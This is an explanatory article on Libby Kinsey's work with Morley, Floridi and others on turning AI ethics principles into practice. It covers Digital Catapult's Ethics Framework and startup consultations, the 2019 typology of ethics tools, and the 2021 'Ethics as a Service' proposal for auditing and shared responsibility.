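# Libby Kinsey on turning AI ethics principles into practical tools

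## Kinsey's route into AI ethics and Digital Catapult's programme for startups, 2018 to 2020

Libby Kinsey is a technologist and former venture investor who worked on artificial intelligence (AI) at Digital Catapult, a UK innovation centre that helps companies adopt new digital technologies. Between 2019 and 2021 she co-wrote three papers on putting AI ethics principles into practice. Companies, governments and universities had published dozens of lists of such principles, but the developers, engineers and designers who build AI systems had little guidance on how to apply them. Jessica Morley of the Oxford Internet Institute was first author of all three, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, was among the co-authors. The papers draw on Digital Catapult's programme for startups, where Floridi chaired a committee that advised the companies on ethics.

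### From venture capital to machine learning

Kinsey took a mathematics degree at Imperial College London and began her career at Intellect, the UK technology industry's trade association. She then spent ten years as an investor at Nesta, an innovation foundation with its own venture fund. Her old staff page, Nesta's *Libby Kinsey*, lists direct investments in companies such as Skimlinks, Playmob and Gnodal, in fields from cloud computing to gaming. In 2012, according to a second Nesta page also titled *Libby Kinsey*, she decided to bet her career on AI. She graduated in machine learning from University College London (UCL) in 2014. She was "fearful" about the change, and credits an older woman she met at a Women in Data meetup with giving her the confidence to make it.

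After UCL she co-founded Project Juno, a London group that linked AI researchers, startups and investors. *Project Juno Releases Comprehensive European AI Landscape* (AI Business, 2016) describes the group's map of European AI startups, which has nine categories. According to a speaker biography (CogX, *Libby Kinsey*), she divided her time between Digital Catapult and an AI startup in Switzerland. By 2019 she was Digital Catapult's lead technologist for AI, and in that role she presented the first of the joint papers at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference (Kinsey, 2019, *A Typology of AI Ethics Tools, Methods and Research*).

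In her earlier writing, Kinsey took an investor's view. In *Where are the Opportunities for Machine Learning Startups?* (Kinsey, 2016), she looked for markets that large corporations had not yet taken, and treated ethical questions mostly as facts about the market. Genome data and medical images could bring better diagnosis and treatment, but they carry "knotty privacy issues". Until toys could process speech without sending it to the cloud, toys that respond to a child without conversation would avoid the privacy worries around talking ones like Mattel's Hello Barbie. She thought search engines ought to score news and social media for trustworthiness, and wondered whether anyone was working on it. She left it to others to speculate about machines making everyone redundant.

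In the Nesta profile, Kinsey is concerned with who builds the technology. Apple's Health app caused controversy by leaving out period tracking, and she thinks this might not have happened if more women had worked on it. She also thinks that computing has an image problem among girls, and that supporting women already in the field is as important as encouraging newcomers.

### Seventy lists of principles

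Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, counted more than 70 documents in three years that recommended ethical principles for AI. Google, IBM and Microsoft had each written one. In May 2019 the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, secured the agreement of 42 governments to a common standard, and three days later a Beijing academy with government backing released a similar set. The lists overlapped a good deal. Floridi and Josh Cowls, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, had boiled them down to five principles, which Morley and colleagues adopted:

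- Beneficence: AI should do good, for people and for the environment.
- Non-maleficence: it should avoid harm, which includes being robust and secure.
- Autonomy: it should respect human values and leave people the power to decide.
- Justice: it should be fair.
- Explicability: people should be able to understand it, and someone should be accountable for it.

Agreement at this level is easy because the words leave so much open. Digital Catapult's *Lessons in practical AI ethics* (2020) notes that there are more than 21 mathematical approaches to fairness, with different outcomes. A lender might try to approve the same share of applicants from two groups, or to make mistakes about the same share of each. If the groups repay at different rates, a useful model generally cannot do both. Somebody has to choose, and the word "fair" on a list of principles doesn't help them do it. Unsurprisingly,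 79% of tech workers in a survey that Morley and colleagues cite wanted practical resources for ethical questions.

The gap also suits companies that would rather not change anything. Ethics washing, which Floridi called "bluewashing", means making misleading claims or taking superficial measures to look more ethical than one is. If a principle comes with no procedure, a company can endorse it without changing what it does, and an outsider can hardly show that the company has broken it. In ethics shopping, a related malpractice, a company picks from the many available codes the one that already fits what it does.

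### The committee and its Framework

Digital Catapult launched its Ethics Committee in July 2018 and gave this gap between "what" and "how" as the reason (Digital Catapult, 2018). Floridi chaired the committee, which had twelve members. Half sat on a steering group that oversaw the principles and tools, and half on a working group, later renamed the Advisory Group, that met the startups. The members included the computer scientist Wendy Hall, the financial lawyer William Blair and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Kinsey was on Digital Catapult's staff but does not appear on the committee's published member lists, so she did not make its decisions.

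The startups came from Machine Intelligence Garage, Digital Catapult's accelerator, which gave young companies computing power and business support. When Digital Catapult (2018) released the first Ethics Framework that September, it called startups perhaps the hardest testing ground for ethical tools, since they have no time for abstract discussion. They also have no old systems to rebuild. Jeremy Silver, the chief executive, said the document was guidance because enforceable rules at such an early stage might put companies off the subject altogether.

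*Ethics as a Service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) describes the Framework as having four levels. The top level contains the five principles. The second interprets them as seven concepts in language closer to business, the third contains a set of questions for each concept, and the fourth contains technical tools. The version that became Digital Catapult's *Ethics Framework* (2021) has 79 questions, unevenly spread.

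| Concept | Questions | An example, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Be clear about the benefits | 10 | Who or what might benefit from the product? |
| Know and manage the risks | 11 | Are there customers the company would turn away? |
| Use data responsibly | 18 | Can people remove themselves from the dataset, and from models trained on it? |
| Be worthy of trust | 17 | Who is accountable if things go wrong? |
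| Promote diversity, equality and inclusion | 8 | Do job interviews include ethical questions? |
| Be open and understandable in communications | 7 | Is there a plan for communicating when something fails? |
| Consider the business model | 8 | What happens to the data if another company buys the firm? |

The committee probably settled on the seven concepts first and grouped them under the five principles later. The principles came out in November 2018, two months after the Framework, and Digital Catapult says it derived the concepts from a reading of existing codes. In 2020 it described the Framework as "devoid of any abstract and high level concepts", and a founder could use the document without coming across the word "non-maleficence".

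Still, a company can follow the Framework from principle to tool. Non-maleficence covers privacy and security, and one of the concepts under it is "Use data responsibly". There a company has to consider whether its training data suits the intended use, and whether it has examined and documented possible biases and has a plan to reduce them. Committee members often pointed out that some recognition systems for connected vehicles work best on white faces and bodies. A team making software that detects people for a car would therefore check who is in its training images and who is missing. At the fourth level, the team can use a Python library, a package of ready-made code, to measure bias in the data. The Framework also linked at that level to the typology, the grid of available tools that Kinsey had presented in 2019. After measuring the bias, the team has to return to the third level, because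 no software can settle how large a gap between groups is acceptable or which definition of fairness the company should adopt.

That is one reason to put questions at the centre. Digital Catapult's own reason was that questions show where a principle affects practice without assuming a universally correct answer. Morley and colleagues connect such questions to discourse ethics, the theory of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas holds that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in open argument, where anyone may object and only the better reason counts.

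The consultations only loosely fit Habermas's idea of discourse. They brought founders together with advisers but did not include the people whose data or jobs were at stake, although Morley and colleagues report that people affected by AI had a say in shaping the seven concepts. Habermas also thought that argument could establish norms binding on everyone, whereas Digital Catapult accepted "a level of relativism" that depended on each person's own values. A founder who works through all 79 questions alone may learn a lot, but is not taking part in discourse in Habermas's sense. The advisers therefore mattered, because they could press a founder who had settled for an easy answer.

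### What the startups did with it

Starting with the accelerator's sixth cohort in 2018, every startup had an ethics consultation as part of its induction. Two members of the Advisory Group led it, using the Framework as the agenda. Digital Catapult told companies that the purpose was not to judge them or remove them from the programme. The advisers looked for trade-offs in the product, and the conversation typically ended with concrete steps the company could take.

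The deep dive lasted a year. Two committee members held intensive conversations with the business team and drew up a roadmap, with milestones and further advice at each stage. The programme also included one-day workshops, where founders worked through real cases together. Companies were assumed to obey the law already, and the programme focused on what Floridi calls post-compliance ethics, the good a company could do beyond its legal duties.

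By April 2020, more than 35 companies had received a consultation. Two had completed a deep dive and six were partway through one. Digital Catapult documented the consultations, removed the companies' names and grouped the issues under the seven concepts.

The most telling of these is about data. Founders commonly equated responsible data use with compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law. Some said they could skip the topic because they held no personal data. Others said they complied and considered the matter closed. The advisers had to keep reopening it, with good reason. A materials company may hold no personal data and still train its model on measurements that are out of date or do not match the conditions of use. A model can also infer things about people from data that contains no personal information, a weakness in the GDPR that the researchers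 Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have documented.

Consent at work was a harder problem. At one manufacturing site, employees received a notice and a request for consent whenever a manager added them to an application. Digital Catapult pointed out that if workers don't feel able to refuse, or expect to suffer for refusing, their consent means little, even though the process appears to respect their autonomy. The Framework's questions don't resolve this, because the problem lies in the relationship between employer and employee, and the startup controls only the software.

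Many founders did not want certain industries to use their products. The advisers suggested that they publish their values, for instance on a website, and write the exclusion into company policy. The advisers also asked what would happen to the company's values, data and software if a buyer with different values acquired it. Founders who sold access through an API had the same worry about downstream customers, and were still looking for ways to keep control.

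Other issues were easier to address. One startup's app won approval for teenagers, so the company made sure it did not promote drinking, smoking or gambling. Founders tended to use "fairness" to mean unbiased data, and needed to be told that they still had to choose which kind of fairness they wanted after cleaning the data. Very small teams found that recruiting through university fairs brought them nearly identical candidates.

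The companies liked having a formal set of questions. It prompted co-founders to discuss their own moral values and how far these should carry over into the business, and it raised issues they had not considered. But they complained that they didn't know who should be responsible for which question, since the person who can check a dataset for bias is seldom the person who runs hiring. Some could not tell which issues to tackle first. Others suggested drop-in clinics for problems that arise later, and the companies frequently asked for a checklist.

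Digital Catapult refused to provide a checklist, arguing that ethics is not a matter of doing the minimum for a stamp of approval. Both this refusal and the decision never to brand a company "fair" or "ethical" make sense as guards against ethics washing, because a startup could not get a badge just by sitting through a consultation. But the founders also had a point, because the Framework covers many topics without ranking them and repeats some questions. In the 2021 version, the question about bias in the data appears under two concepts, and the section on diversity has two questions about the same recruitment policy. Digital Catapult answered that the deep dive helps a company set priorities, which was true for the eight companies that had started one.

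### How much the 2020 results can bear

Digital Catapult ran the programme, collected the feedback and wrote the report. It described the startups' interest as "universally high", but this is somewhat less reliable because the companies were receiving free computing power and investment support from the organisation asking them. However, the consultation was a standard part of joining, so the enthusiasm did not come only from founders who had volunteered for an ethics session. The advisers found something worth discussing even in companies that had looked harmless on paper. The report is good evidence of which questions early-stage AI companies run into and which ones they misunderstand.

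The report has much weaker evidence on whether the advice changed anything. Each consultation was meant to start a tangible change in the business, but the report includes no count of companies that made one, no follow-up on the agreed steps and no comparison with startups outside the programme. Its most striking example is that some startups had dropped projects for the sake of fairness. But founders seem to have told the advisers about these decisions, so they may reflect the founders more than the consultations.

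The committee could advise companies but not pass or fail them. It thought this made conversations franker, which is plausible, since few founders would volunteer a weakness to someone who could expel them. But it also meant that a company could ignore the advice. Floridi cautions in his foreword that the trials involved startups in one country, and that nobody should presume the results hold for large firms or public bodies.

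### After April 2020

The programme grew for a while. By May 2020, more than 80 companies had joined the accelerator, and Digital Catapult (2020) appointed six new advisers, including the philosopher Carissa Véliz and the mathematician Maurice Chiodo. Digital Catapult (2021) added Elisabeth Ling and Jonathan Drori to the Steering Board, again citing demand from startups. That year, Morley and colleagues presented the Framework, the consultations and the committee together as a partial pilot of their proposal for Ethics as a Service.

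Digital Catapult also had a more ambitious plan for an Applied AI Ethics Hub, with a directory of tools, test environments where companies could try them safely, and evidence on whether responsible AI pays. It hoped to launch the hub at full scale in 2020/21, but in April 2020 the funding was still pending. In January 2020 it had also convened a working group of larger UK organisations that buy and deploy AI. The group's report, Digital Catapult's *Challenges to Responsible AI Adoption in Industry* (2021), opens with the difficulty of defining roles and responsibilities, a complaint much like the one the startups had made.

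Other staff continued the work. In *Responsible innovation does not happen overnight*, Coulson (2022), Digital Catapult's senior technologist for responsible and ethical AI, argued that ethics has to be part of a product from the start of development. By March 2024 the ethics work was part of BridgeAI, a publicly funded programme to spread AI through British industry. Digital Catapult's *Operationalising ethics in AI* (2024) still offered companies the Ethics Framework, now alongside ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI, and advised them that they usually didn't need to build an evaluation system from scratch.

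## The 2019 review of AI ethics tools

The lowest level of the Ethics Framework pointed startups to a grid of tools called the typology. Morley and colleagues built it for *From What to How*, which they released as a preprint in May 2019 and published in *Science and Engineering Ethics* that December. Kinsey's NeurIPS workshop talk that month was based on a shorter version of the paper. To the team, a tool was almost anything that could help turn a principle into a design decision, from a list of questions to a package of code.

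### From 1,000 search results to 35 boxes

Earlier researchers had interviewed staff at five companies that develop AI. The developers knew that ethics might matter to their work, but their employers seemed to give them no tools for dealing with it. Morley and colleagues suspected that such tools existed but hadn't spread beyond the academic literature, so they searched it.

The review team searched Google, arXiv (a preprint server) and Scopus (a database of academic publications), and browsed the ethics categories of PhilPapers, an index of philosophy. The first searches, in February 2019, and weekly alerts until mid-July produced more than 1,000 results. The team checked whether each one was relevant, whether a machine learning developer could act on it, and whether it applied across industries. They reviewed 425 sources, including some on Habermas's discourse ethics, added after a peer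 reviewer suggested it as a framework.

The typology is a grid of 35 boxes, with a row for each of the five principles and a column for each of seven stages of development. The stages come from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator: business and use-case development, design, procurement of training and test data, building, testing, deployment and monitoring. Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025), in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, report that the grid contains 106 tools.

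A principle like autonomy is too broad to sort tools by, so the team first broke each principle into requirements for a system, adapted from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. Non-maleficence became seven requirements, including privacy, accuracy, resistance to attack and a fallback plan. Autonomy became only two: users should be able to make informed decisions about the system, and people should oversee it.

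The team then classified each tool by the requirement it met and the stage at which someone could use it. In the workshop version, Kinsey and her co-authors give the example of audit studies, which investigate whether an algorithm is biased. These belong under justice, which requires avoiding bias, and under the monitoring stage, because the algorithm is already in use.

### One row of the grid

Morley and colleagues print the row for non-maleficence in full.

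| Stage | Tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Business and use case | Seven principles of privacy by design | Tell a company to prevent privacy problems in advance, make privacy the default and protect data for as long as it exists |
| Design | Privacy impact assessment | Takes a company step by step through the privacy risks of a planned system |
| Training and test data | DataMin | Reduces the input to the data that the program needs |
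| Building | Tutorial on adversarial robustness | Teaches developers to train models that resist inputs altered to fool them |
| Testing | Verification method for autonomous agents | Checks that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe |
| Deployment | AI Now Institute's policy toolkit | Gives lawyers and policy advocates questions to ask when a public service considers an automated system |
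| Monitoring | Privacy audit procedure | Checks a system against eight principles, such as collecting only limited data and using it for a stated purpose |

Suppose a firm is building software that flags benefit claims for an official to check. Under privacy by design, the firm would first consider whether it needs claimants' full records. It would use the impact assessment to turn the answer into design requirements, and could then use DataMin to remove unnecessary fields before the data reached the program. Adversarial training would make it harder for a claimant to evade the software by slightly altering an application. Before a council bought the product, campaigners could use the AI Now questions to find out who would be accountable for its mistakes. Once the software was running, the audit would check whether the firm still used the records only for its stated purpose.

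The firm would have no use for the verification method, which is for agents such as robots that choose their own actions. Even for these agents the guarantee is limited, because a robot that wrongly believes its path is clear can pass the check and still run into someone. The AI Now toolkit is also an odd fit in a review of tools for developers, since it is meant for people who scrutinise their work. So the row is a list of options rather than a sequence of steps, and few products would need all of them.

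### Speed cameras and speed bumps

Morley and colleagues wanted the tools to support pro-ethical design, Floridi's term for design that makes people face an ethical choice without making the choice for them. They did not want developers to complete one task from every box, because they thought this would reduce ethics to box-ticking.

"From What to How" uses traffic to explain the difference between "ethics by design" and pro-ethical design. A speed bump is ethics by design because it builds in the right behaviour and leaves drivers no choice, so it slows even an ambulance on its way to an emergency. A speed camera is pro-ethical because drivers can still speed and pay the fine, but have to decide whether their reason is good enough.

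A tool works like the camera when it starts an argument that a team would not otherwise have had. The dataset nutrition label, for example, summarises what is in a dataset so that developers can discuss whether to use it. Some audit methods also let outsiders question a design decision and ask for a change. In this way, the tools are supposed to serve the same purpose as conversation in discourse ethics.

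The comparison to a speed camera doesn't suit every tool in the grid. DataMin is closer to a speed bump because the program cannot use data it never receives, which is often what people want for privacy. Speed cameras work because drivers are fined. A developer who skips a list of questions usually faces no penalty, so most of these tools are more like a sign showing drivers their speed.

### What the team found

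The tools were concentrated on explicability at the testing stage. Most of them were statistical methods that explain a model's prediction after the model has made it. LIME, one of the best known, fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around a single case. Another, SHAP, divides the prediction among the inputs, so a lender can see how much an applicant's income raised or lowered the score.

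Morley and colleagues suggest two reasons for the glut of tools for explaining models. Explaining a model looks like a mathematical problem, so it attracts technical solutions. Explicability also supports the other principles, because people can more easily check whether a system is fair or safe if they can see how it works. But Morley and colleagues consider these tools "at most necessary but not sufficient". A loan applicant can't learn from a breakdown of her score what the lender designed the system to do or why it chose that design, and the breakdown gives her no control over what the system infers about her.

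Nearly all the tools for beneficence were for the planning stages. The danger is that a company writes a principle into its business case but loses it during coding, before the product launches.

The review found almost no tools for the deployment stage. Few tools helped developers assess a system's effects on the individuals who encounter it, and even fewer dealt with its effects on society as a whole. Morley and colleagues think this is because human behaviour is hard to capture in a simple, general tool. They also found that developers tended to treat predictions as decisions. A doctor who sees a risk score may follow or overrule it, but there was little research on how people make that choice or how to design systems that leave them free to make it.

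Their mortgage example shows how a tool for explicability can fail the person it is meant to help. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for the system to decide otherwise. In the example, a lender approves men who earn at least £40,000 and women who earn at least £50,000, and turns down a woman who earns £45,000. The lender tells her, truthfully, that she would have got the mortgage on £50,000. She would also have got it on her present salary if she were a man, but the lender chooses which counterfactual to send and has no reason to send that one.

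In the preprint, Morley and colleagues doubted that counterfactual explanations would help the public interpret such systems at all. In the published version they say only that the explanations won't be sufficient, and call them "important for many reasons". The softer wording is fairer, because the same method could expose discrimination by the lender. An auditor could switch the applicant's gender, keep everything else the same and see whether the decision changes. This works less well if the model never receives the applicant's gender but relies on something correlated with it, such as a history of part-time work.

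Morley and colleagues found that most of the tools came with little help on how to use them in practice. Even when the code was freely available, the documentation was often limited and developers needed a lot of skill to use it. It was also unclear what the tools would achieve in a real company, which made it hard to justify spending money on better ones. The researchers worried that, in the meantime, the tools might only help the most vocal groups build their values into products.

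### Arvan's trilemma and the recommendations

Better documentation may not be enough, because Morley and colleagues think that almost all the tools run into what the philosopher Marcus Arvan calls the moral-semantic trilemma. Arvan was writing about how to program ethics into machines. If the programmer gives a moral term one strict meaning, the machine will apply it in cases where it makes no sense. If the meaning is flexible, the term can be used to justify nearly anything. If the machine learns the meaning on its own, nobody can predict what it will do.

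A fairness test with a fixed threshold is arguably too strict in this sense, and a principle like "respect for user privacy" too flexible. But the trilemma is probably less serious for tools than for machines. A developer who gets a silly result from a strict test can overrule it, which is roughly what people are meant to do under pro-ethical design anyway.

The team's remedy is to bring in people who are used to arguing about contested terms, such as philosophers, lawyers and social scientists. Developers should also keep returning to their principles as they build, checking whether they still follow the ones they started with and whether they should continue to. The paper ends with a list of jobs for the research community:

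- agree on a common language
- create tools that give people a meaningful part in design at every stage
- evaluate the existing tools
- share methods and software openly
- publish worked examples that follow one principle through all the stages
- find business models that reward ethical work

The worked examples would have been especially useful. The non-maleficence row contains seven separate pieces of work, and nobody had taken a single product through all of them, so it only resembles a worked example. The business models may be the hardest part, because a company that does all this alone takes on costs that its competitors avoid. Morley and colleagues concede that going first could be a disadvantage.

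### How far to trust the grid

Morley and colleagues excluded tools made for a single industry and had no access to those that companies keep for themselves or their clients. They also left out most of the research on fairness in machine learning, reasoning that a decade of work would not fit into one row of a table. That omission is understandable, but it weakens their claim about explicability, because the justice row might have looked just as crowded if they had included the many statistical methods for measuring fairness.

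The search terms also affected the results. Four of the fifteen concern data handling (privacy, data protection, data minimisation and data sharing), and none is "fairness", "safety" or "explanation". Unsurprisingly, four of the seven tools in the non-maleficence row are about privacy. The large number of explanation tools is a little more convincing as a finding, since "transparency" was the only term that pointed towards them.

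Sorting the tools also took judgement. Kinsey and her co-authors put data statements, which developers fill in when they assemble a language dataset, under justice because they can reduce bias. But explicability requires documenting datasets, and non-maleficence requires dealing with bias in data, so data statements could have gone in any of three rows. A peer reviewer complained that the requirements themselves looked ad hoc, asking why fundamental rights came under beneficence and why they didn't include privacy. Kinsey and her co-authors agreed that these were open questions and left them for philosophers. They don't report having two people sort the tools independently, which would have shown how often such judgements differ.

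The grid is more useful as a catalogue than as a measurement. Even if every tool were sorted perfectly, the number in a box would be a poor guide to how well developers can act on a principle, because one tool that everybody uses helps developers more than thirty abandoned prototypes. The grid also gives equal weight to a tutorial and a piece of working software, and it doesn't show whether either has ever changed a product.

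The finding on usability has a different weakness. The team screened its search results for whether developers could act on them, then concluded that the "vast majority" of the tools were not actionable, so the screening must have been generous. The team also published no score for each tool and did not watch anyone try to use one, which makes the finding an impression based on wide reading.

### Later reviews

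The paper's title caught on. The 2024 review *The rise of checkbox AI ethics* credits it with the call to move "from what to how" and describes the many practical approaches that have appeared since. Several researchers have reviewed these approaches.

Ayling and Chapman (2021), in *Putting AI ethics to work*, collected 169 documents and found 39 that contained a practical tool. They compared these with older ways of controlling technology, such as environmental impact assessment and financial audit. The law often requires an environmental assessment to involve the public, and outside accountants audit a company's books. By contrast, developers, managers and quality staff applied the AI tools, with little involvement from users or the people a system might harm. Nearly all the tools were for self-assessment, and only standards from the engineering body IEEE required anyone outside the company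 to verify the result. All sixteen AI impact assessments used a checklist or questionnaire.

Ayling and Chapman divided development into almost the same stages but found the tools concentrated in the use-case and design stages, not in testing. They had not tried to cover computational techniques, such as methods for explaining models. The two reviews probably differ because they counted different things, which is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from where tools cluster. Both reviews found that the tools largely neglect the people affected by AI, and this finding is more reliable than the one about stages because they reached it in different ways.

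Other critics think the tools misrepresent the work of AI ethics. Wong, Madaio and Merrill, in *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), examined 27 AI ethics toolkits and found a mismatch between the work they call for and the support they provide for it. *The ethico-politics of design toolkits*, which draws on earlier reviews, makes the more basic objection that most toolkits oversimplify ethics, which limits how much change they can bring about.

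The 2019 grid also fits generative AI poorly. A startup that builds its product on another company's language model has no training data to procure and may know little about the data the model learned from, so it has little control over anything in the data procurement column. Many of the newer tools are tests for finished models. *Who is Responsible?* (2025), a survey of responsible generative AI, cites several benchmarks that check language models for safety or for leaks of private information. These would go in the typology's testing column, which was already the fullest. They don't show what happens when a particular company's customers use the model.

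The most direct attempt to improve on the typology is by Hladikova and colleagues. They went through its 106 tools, dropped those no longer available, and added newer resources such as the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. They turned the result into an open-source website with a section for each stage, a page for self-driving cars and a search function that answers questions in ordinary language. Morley and colleagues had hoped the typology would become a searchable database, and this website comes close.

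In January 2024 Hladikova and colleagues sent a survey about the site to 40 self-driving car companies. Only nine people replied, two of them with incomplete answers. The respondents found the site relatable, but their comments were similar to the complaints of 2019. They said the language was still too high-level, and they wanted more detail, precise instructions and examples.

The finding on usability probably still holds, although nine replies are weak evidence, and people who ignored the survey may have found the site even less useful. Researchers now test usability more often. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) covers 37 publications that discuss evaluations of such tools, and most of the evaluations tested whether people could use the tools. Far fewer examined whether the tools changed how anyone developed AI. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible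 AI Governance* (2025) still found a lack of empirically proven methods. A tool can be easy to use without changing the product, and researchers know much less about whether tools change products than about whether developers like the tools.

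## The 2021 proposal for Ethics as a Service

The 2019 review found that flexible tools gave little protection against ethics washing, while strict ones ignored the context of the product. In *Ethics as a Service* (June 2021), Morley and colleagues, again including Kinsey and Floridi, asked whether this made the attempt at pro-ethical design futile. *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2023) cites a similar suggestion, that AI ethics is useless because nobody has put it into operation.

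Morley and colleagues think the critics expect the wrong thing of principles, which they compare to a constitution. A constitution doesn't directly help anyone regulate medical appliances, but nobody thinks it a bad constitution for that reason. The comparison also shows that AI ethics lacked an equivalent of the legislatures that write detailed laws under a constitution and the courts that enforce them. It mostly had tools that a company could use or ignore.

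### Three faults in the tools

The authors find three faults in the tools. One is that researchers have seldom tested whether the tools work, even though they set a standard for judging AI systems. A company can therefore pick the tool whose interpretation of a principle is most convenient. For example, it could choose a method of explanation that hides a pattern of injustice and still truthfully report that it had explained its model.

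Many tools can also identify a problem, such as bias in a dataset, but give little help with correcting it. They may offer a technical fix for a harm with social causes. If the developers choose the pass mark themselves, a pass shows only that the system meets their own standard. The result also does not determine who in the company has to act on it.

The last fault is that developers often treat the tools as a one-off test, which they complete for compliance and then forget. This can be worse than having no tool, because a team that passed a test at the start may stop looking for problems.

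The complaint about diagnosis seems to conflict with Morley and colleagues' own ideal of pro-ethical design, which is supposed to leave the choice to people. A tool that prescribed the remedy would take some of that choice away. The other two complaints are stronger. Morley and colleagues also admit that they are generalising, and that some of the faults shrink when a company combines tools with other measures, as Digital Catapult did with its consultations.

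Morley and colleagues think the effort is worthwhile mainly because other fields have managed it. Medical ethics and research ethics also began with abstract principles, and both now protect people by combining law, policies and procedures with discussion of the particular case. This is good evidence that principles can work, but it may not carry over to AI. A scientist who wants to test a drug on patients generally needs an ethics committee's approval. Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that AI development lacks much of what makes principles effective in medicine, including a common aim, long-established professional norms and legal accountability. Morley and colleagues could reply that they are trying to build some of this, but a company would have to adopt their version voluntarily.

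### A fixed procedure with changing content

To stop ethics from being a one-off test, the authors want companies to review a system in at least three phases:

- Validation: is the team building the right system?
- Verification: is the team building it in the right way?
- Evaluation: does the system still work in the right way once people are using it, and should the team revise it?

A system can pass in one phase and fail in another. Suppose a school buys software that predicts exam results accurately and treats all groups of pupils alike. The software passes verification, but if the school wanted to identify pupils who need help and the software can't do that, the developers built the wrong system. Evaluation is probably the hardest phase to carry out, since the 2019 review found few tools for assessing a system's effects on people after release.

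The three phases are part of the first of two compromises, which is meant to avoid being too strict or too flexible. A company would follow the same procedure every time, but what the principles require would depend on the context. The authors expect these requirements to differ between a hospital and a school, or between Europe and Asia, and to change over time.

A company that accepted this compromise would make three commitments. It would agree on common principles with everyone its products are likely to affect, review them perhaps once a year, and justify every design decision by reference to them. It would use a repeatable procedure to turn each principle into technical standards. It would also arrange oversight in all three phases. Morley and colleagues cite privacy engineering as a precedent because its practitioners work systematically towards an acceptable level of privacy without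 assuming that every system needs the same protections.

A fixed procedure lets people check whether a company followed it, even if they disagree about what fairness means. If the team has to record the trade-offs it made, outsiders can at least challenge them. But a company can follow a procedure exactly, still reach a bad decision, and then use its records to defend that decision.

The paper is also not quite consistent about what the procedure should achieve. It says that ethical practice is not an end-goal that anyone can objectively measure or compare. Later it says that one algorithm can be fairer than another, or than its own earlier version, although calling an algorithm fair in absolute terms makes no sense. The later position is more useful, because a company that could never compare two versions of its product could not tell whether the procedure was helping.

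### Outside auditors and inside auditors

A procedure that the company runs alone is still open to ethics washing, so somebody else has to check it, most obviously an external auditor. Morley and colleagues use "audit" for any structured process that compares an organisation's past or present behaviour with relevant principles or norms. Several kinds existed by 2021. Aequitas, an open-source toolkit, tests algorithms for bias. In a "sock-puppet" audit, researchers create fake users and watch how a platform treats them. The accountancy firm PwC had included ethical audits in its framework for responsible AI, and the UK's data protection regulator was developing an auditing framework of its own.

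An external auditor has less reason than the company to overlook a problem, but may not be able to find it. Morley and colleagues list many obstacles:

- Audits tend to examine parts of a system and miss how the whole behaves.
- Most take place after release, when the system may already have harmed someone.
- Trade secrets and data protection law can keep the auditor away from the evidence.
- Developers change their software quickly and often document it badly.
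- The auditor may lack the expertise or computing power to examine a large system.

Another worry is that if ethics is the auditor's job, employees may stop thinking about it, lose the skill and feel less responsible for what they build.

Deborah Raji and colleagues had proposed internal audits in 2020 as a practical alternative. A dedicated team of employees, separate from the developers, would have full access and could look for harms before release. Software companies already review code and test for reliability in much the same way. But the auditors would work for the company they were auditing, and companies have little incentive to closely examine a technology that makes them money.

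The second compromise is therefore to share responsibility between insiders and outsiders. It draws on Floridi's work on distributed responsibility, which concerns results that no single person causes. A good arrangement would combine many small contributions, such as an engineer's doubt, a board member's question and a user's complaint. It would also limit the effect of bad ones, so that a manager who tried to fake the process couldn't corrupt all of it. This aim is sensible, but the arrangement only works if the participants are independent of one another. If the company chooses and pays all of them, the same pressure may affect them all.

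### The comparison with cloud computing

The proposal's name comes from cloud computing, in which companies rent computing services over the internet. Morley and colleagues match three common kinds of cloud service with three ways of dividing ethical work.

| Cloud service | What the customer gets | Who does the ethical work | The authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software as a service | A finished program with few options | A third party sets the principles and the process, and audits the company | "Devolved", and too strict |
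| Infrastructure as a service | Servers and storage, with control over what runs on them | The company writes its own principles, chooses the process and audits itself | "Centralised", and too flexible |
| Platform as a service | A ready-made base on which to build its own software | An independent board provides the base, and practitioners apply it to each product | Ethics as a Service |

The labels are easy to mix up. "Devolved" here means the company has handed responsibility to an outsider, who then decides everything, while "centralised" means the company has kept all the responsibility.

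The analogy explains the division of labour well but is less helpful on enforcement. The board is supposed to judge whether a company's software is ethical, which a cloud provider doesn't normally do for its customers. Cloud customers can also switch providers, and a company that could switch ethics boards might look for a lenient one.

"Ethics as a service" also sounds like something a technology company would sell, and Google was planning to advise other companies on AI ethics at the time. Morley and colleagues distance themselves from a version they call "technocratic", in which a large firm claims to audit its customers' systems for ethical integrity. They base their own version on discourse ethics.

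### Who does what

The independent board has three jobs:

- It negotiates an ethical code with the people and businesses that the company's systems may affect, and takes the environment into account.
- It sets the process for validation, verification and evaluation. This includes defining the principles in context, supplying a range of tools that have proved effective, trying to foresee harms, and having a way to shut down a system that breaches the code and repair the damage.
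- It regularly audits the company's whole behaviour, including whether practitioners follow the process and whether the company is serious about ethics.

The practitioners also have three:

- They define the principles for the context in which they work.
- They choose suitable tools and use them while designing the system.
- They publicly document how they followed the process, with who made each decision, when and why.

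Both lists include defining the principles in context. Perhaps the authors meant the board to give a general definition for the company and the practitioners to adapt it to each product, but they don't explain how the two would divide the work or whose view would prevail if they disagreed. The requirement for effective tools is a bigger problem, because the authors' first complaint was that hardly anyone had tested the tools. A new board would therefore have few proven ones to offer.

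*Ethics as a Service* has no worked example, so this one is invented. A ten-person startup is building software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Its board brings together applicants, recruiters and a disability charity to agree on a code. The applicants don't much mind software deciding which CVs a recruiter reads first, but they object to it rejecting people. So the startup decides to build a product that ranks CVs but rejects nobody. This step, validation, has changed the product before anyone has measured any bias.

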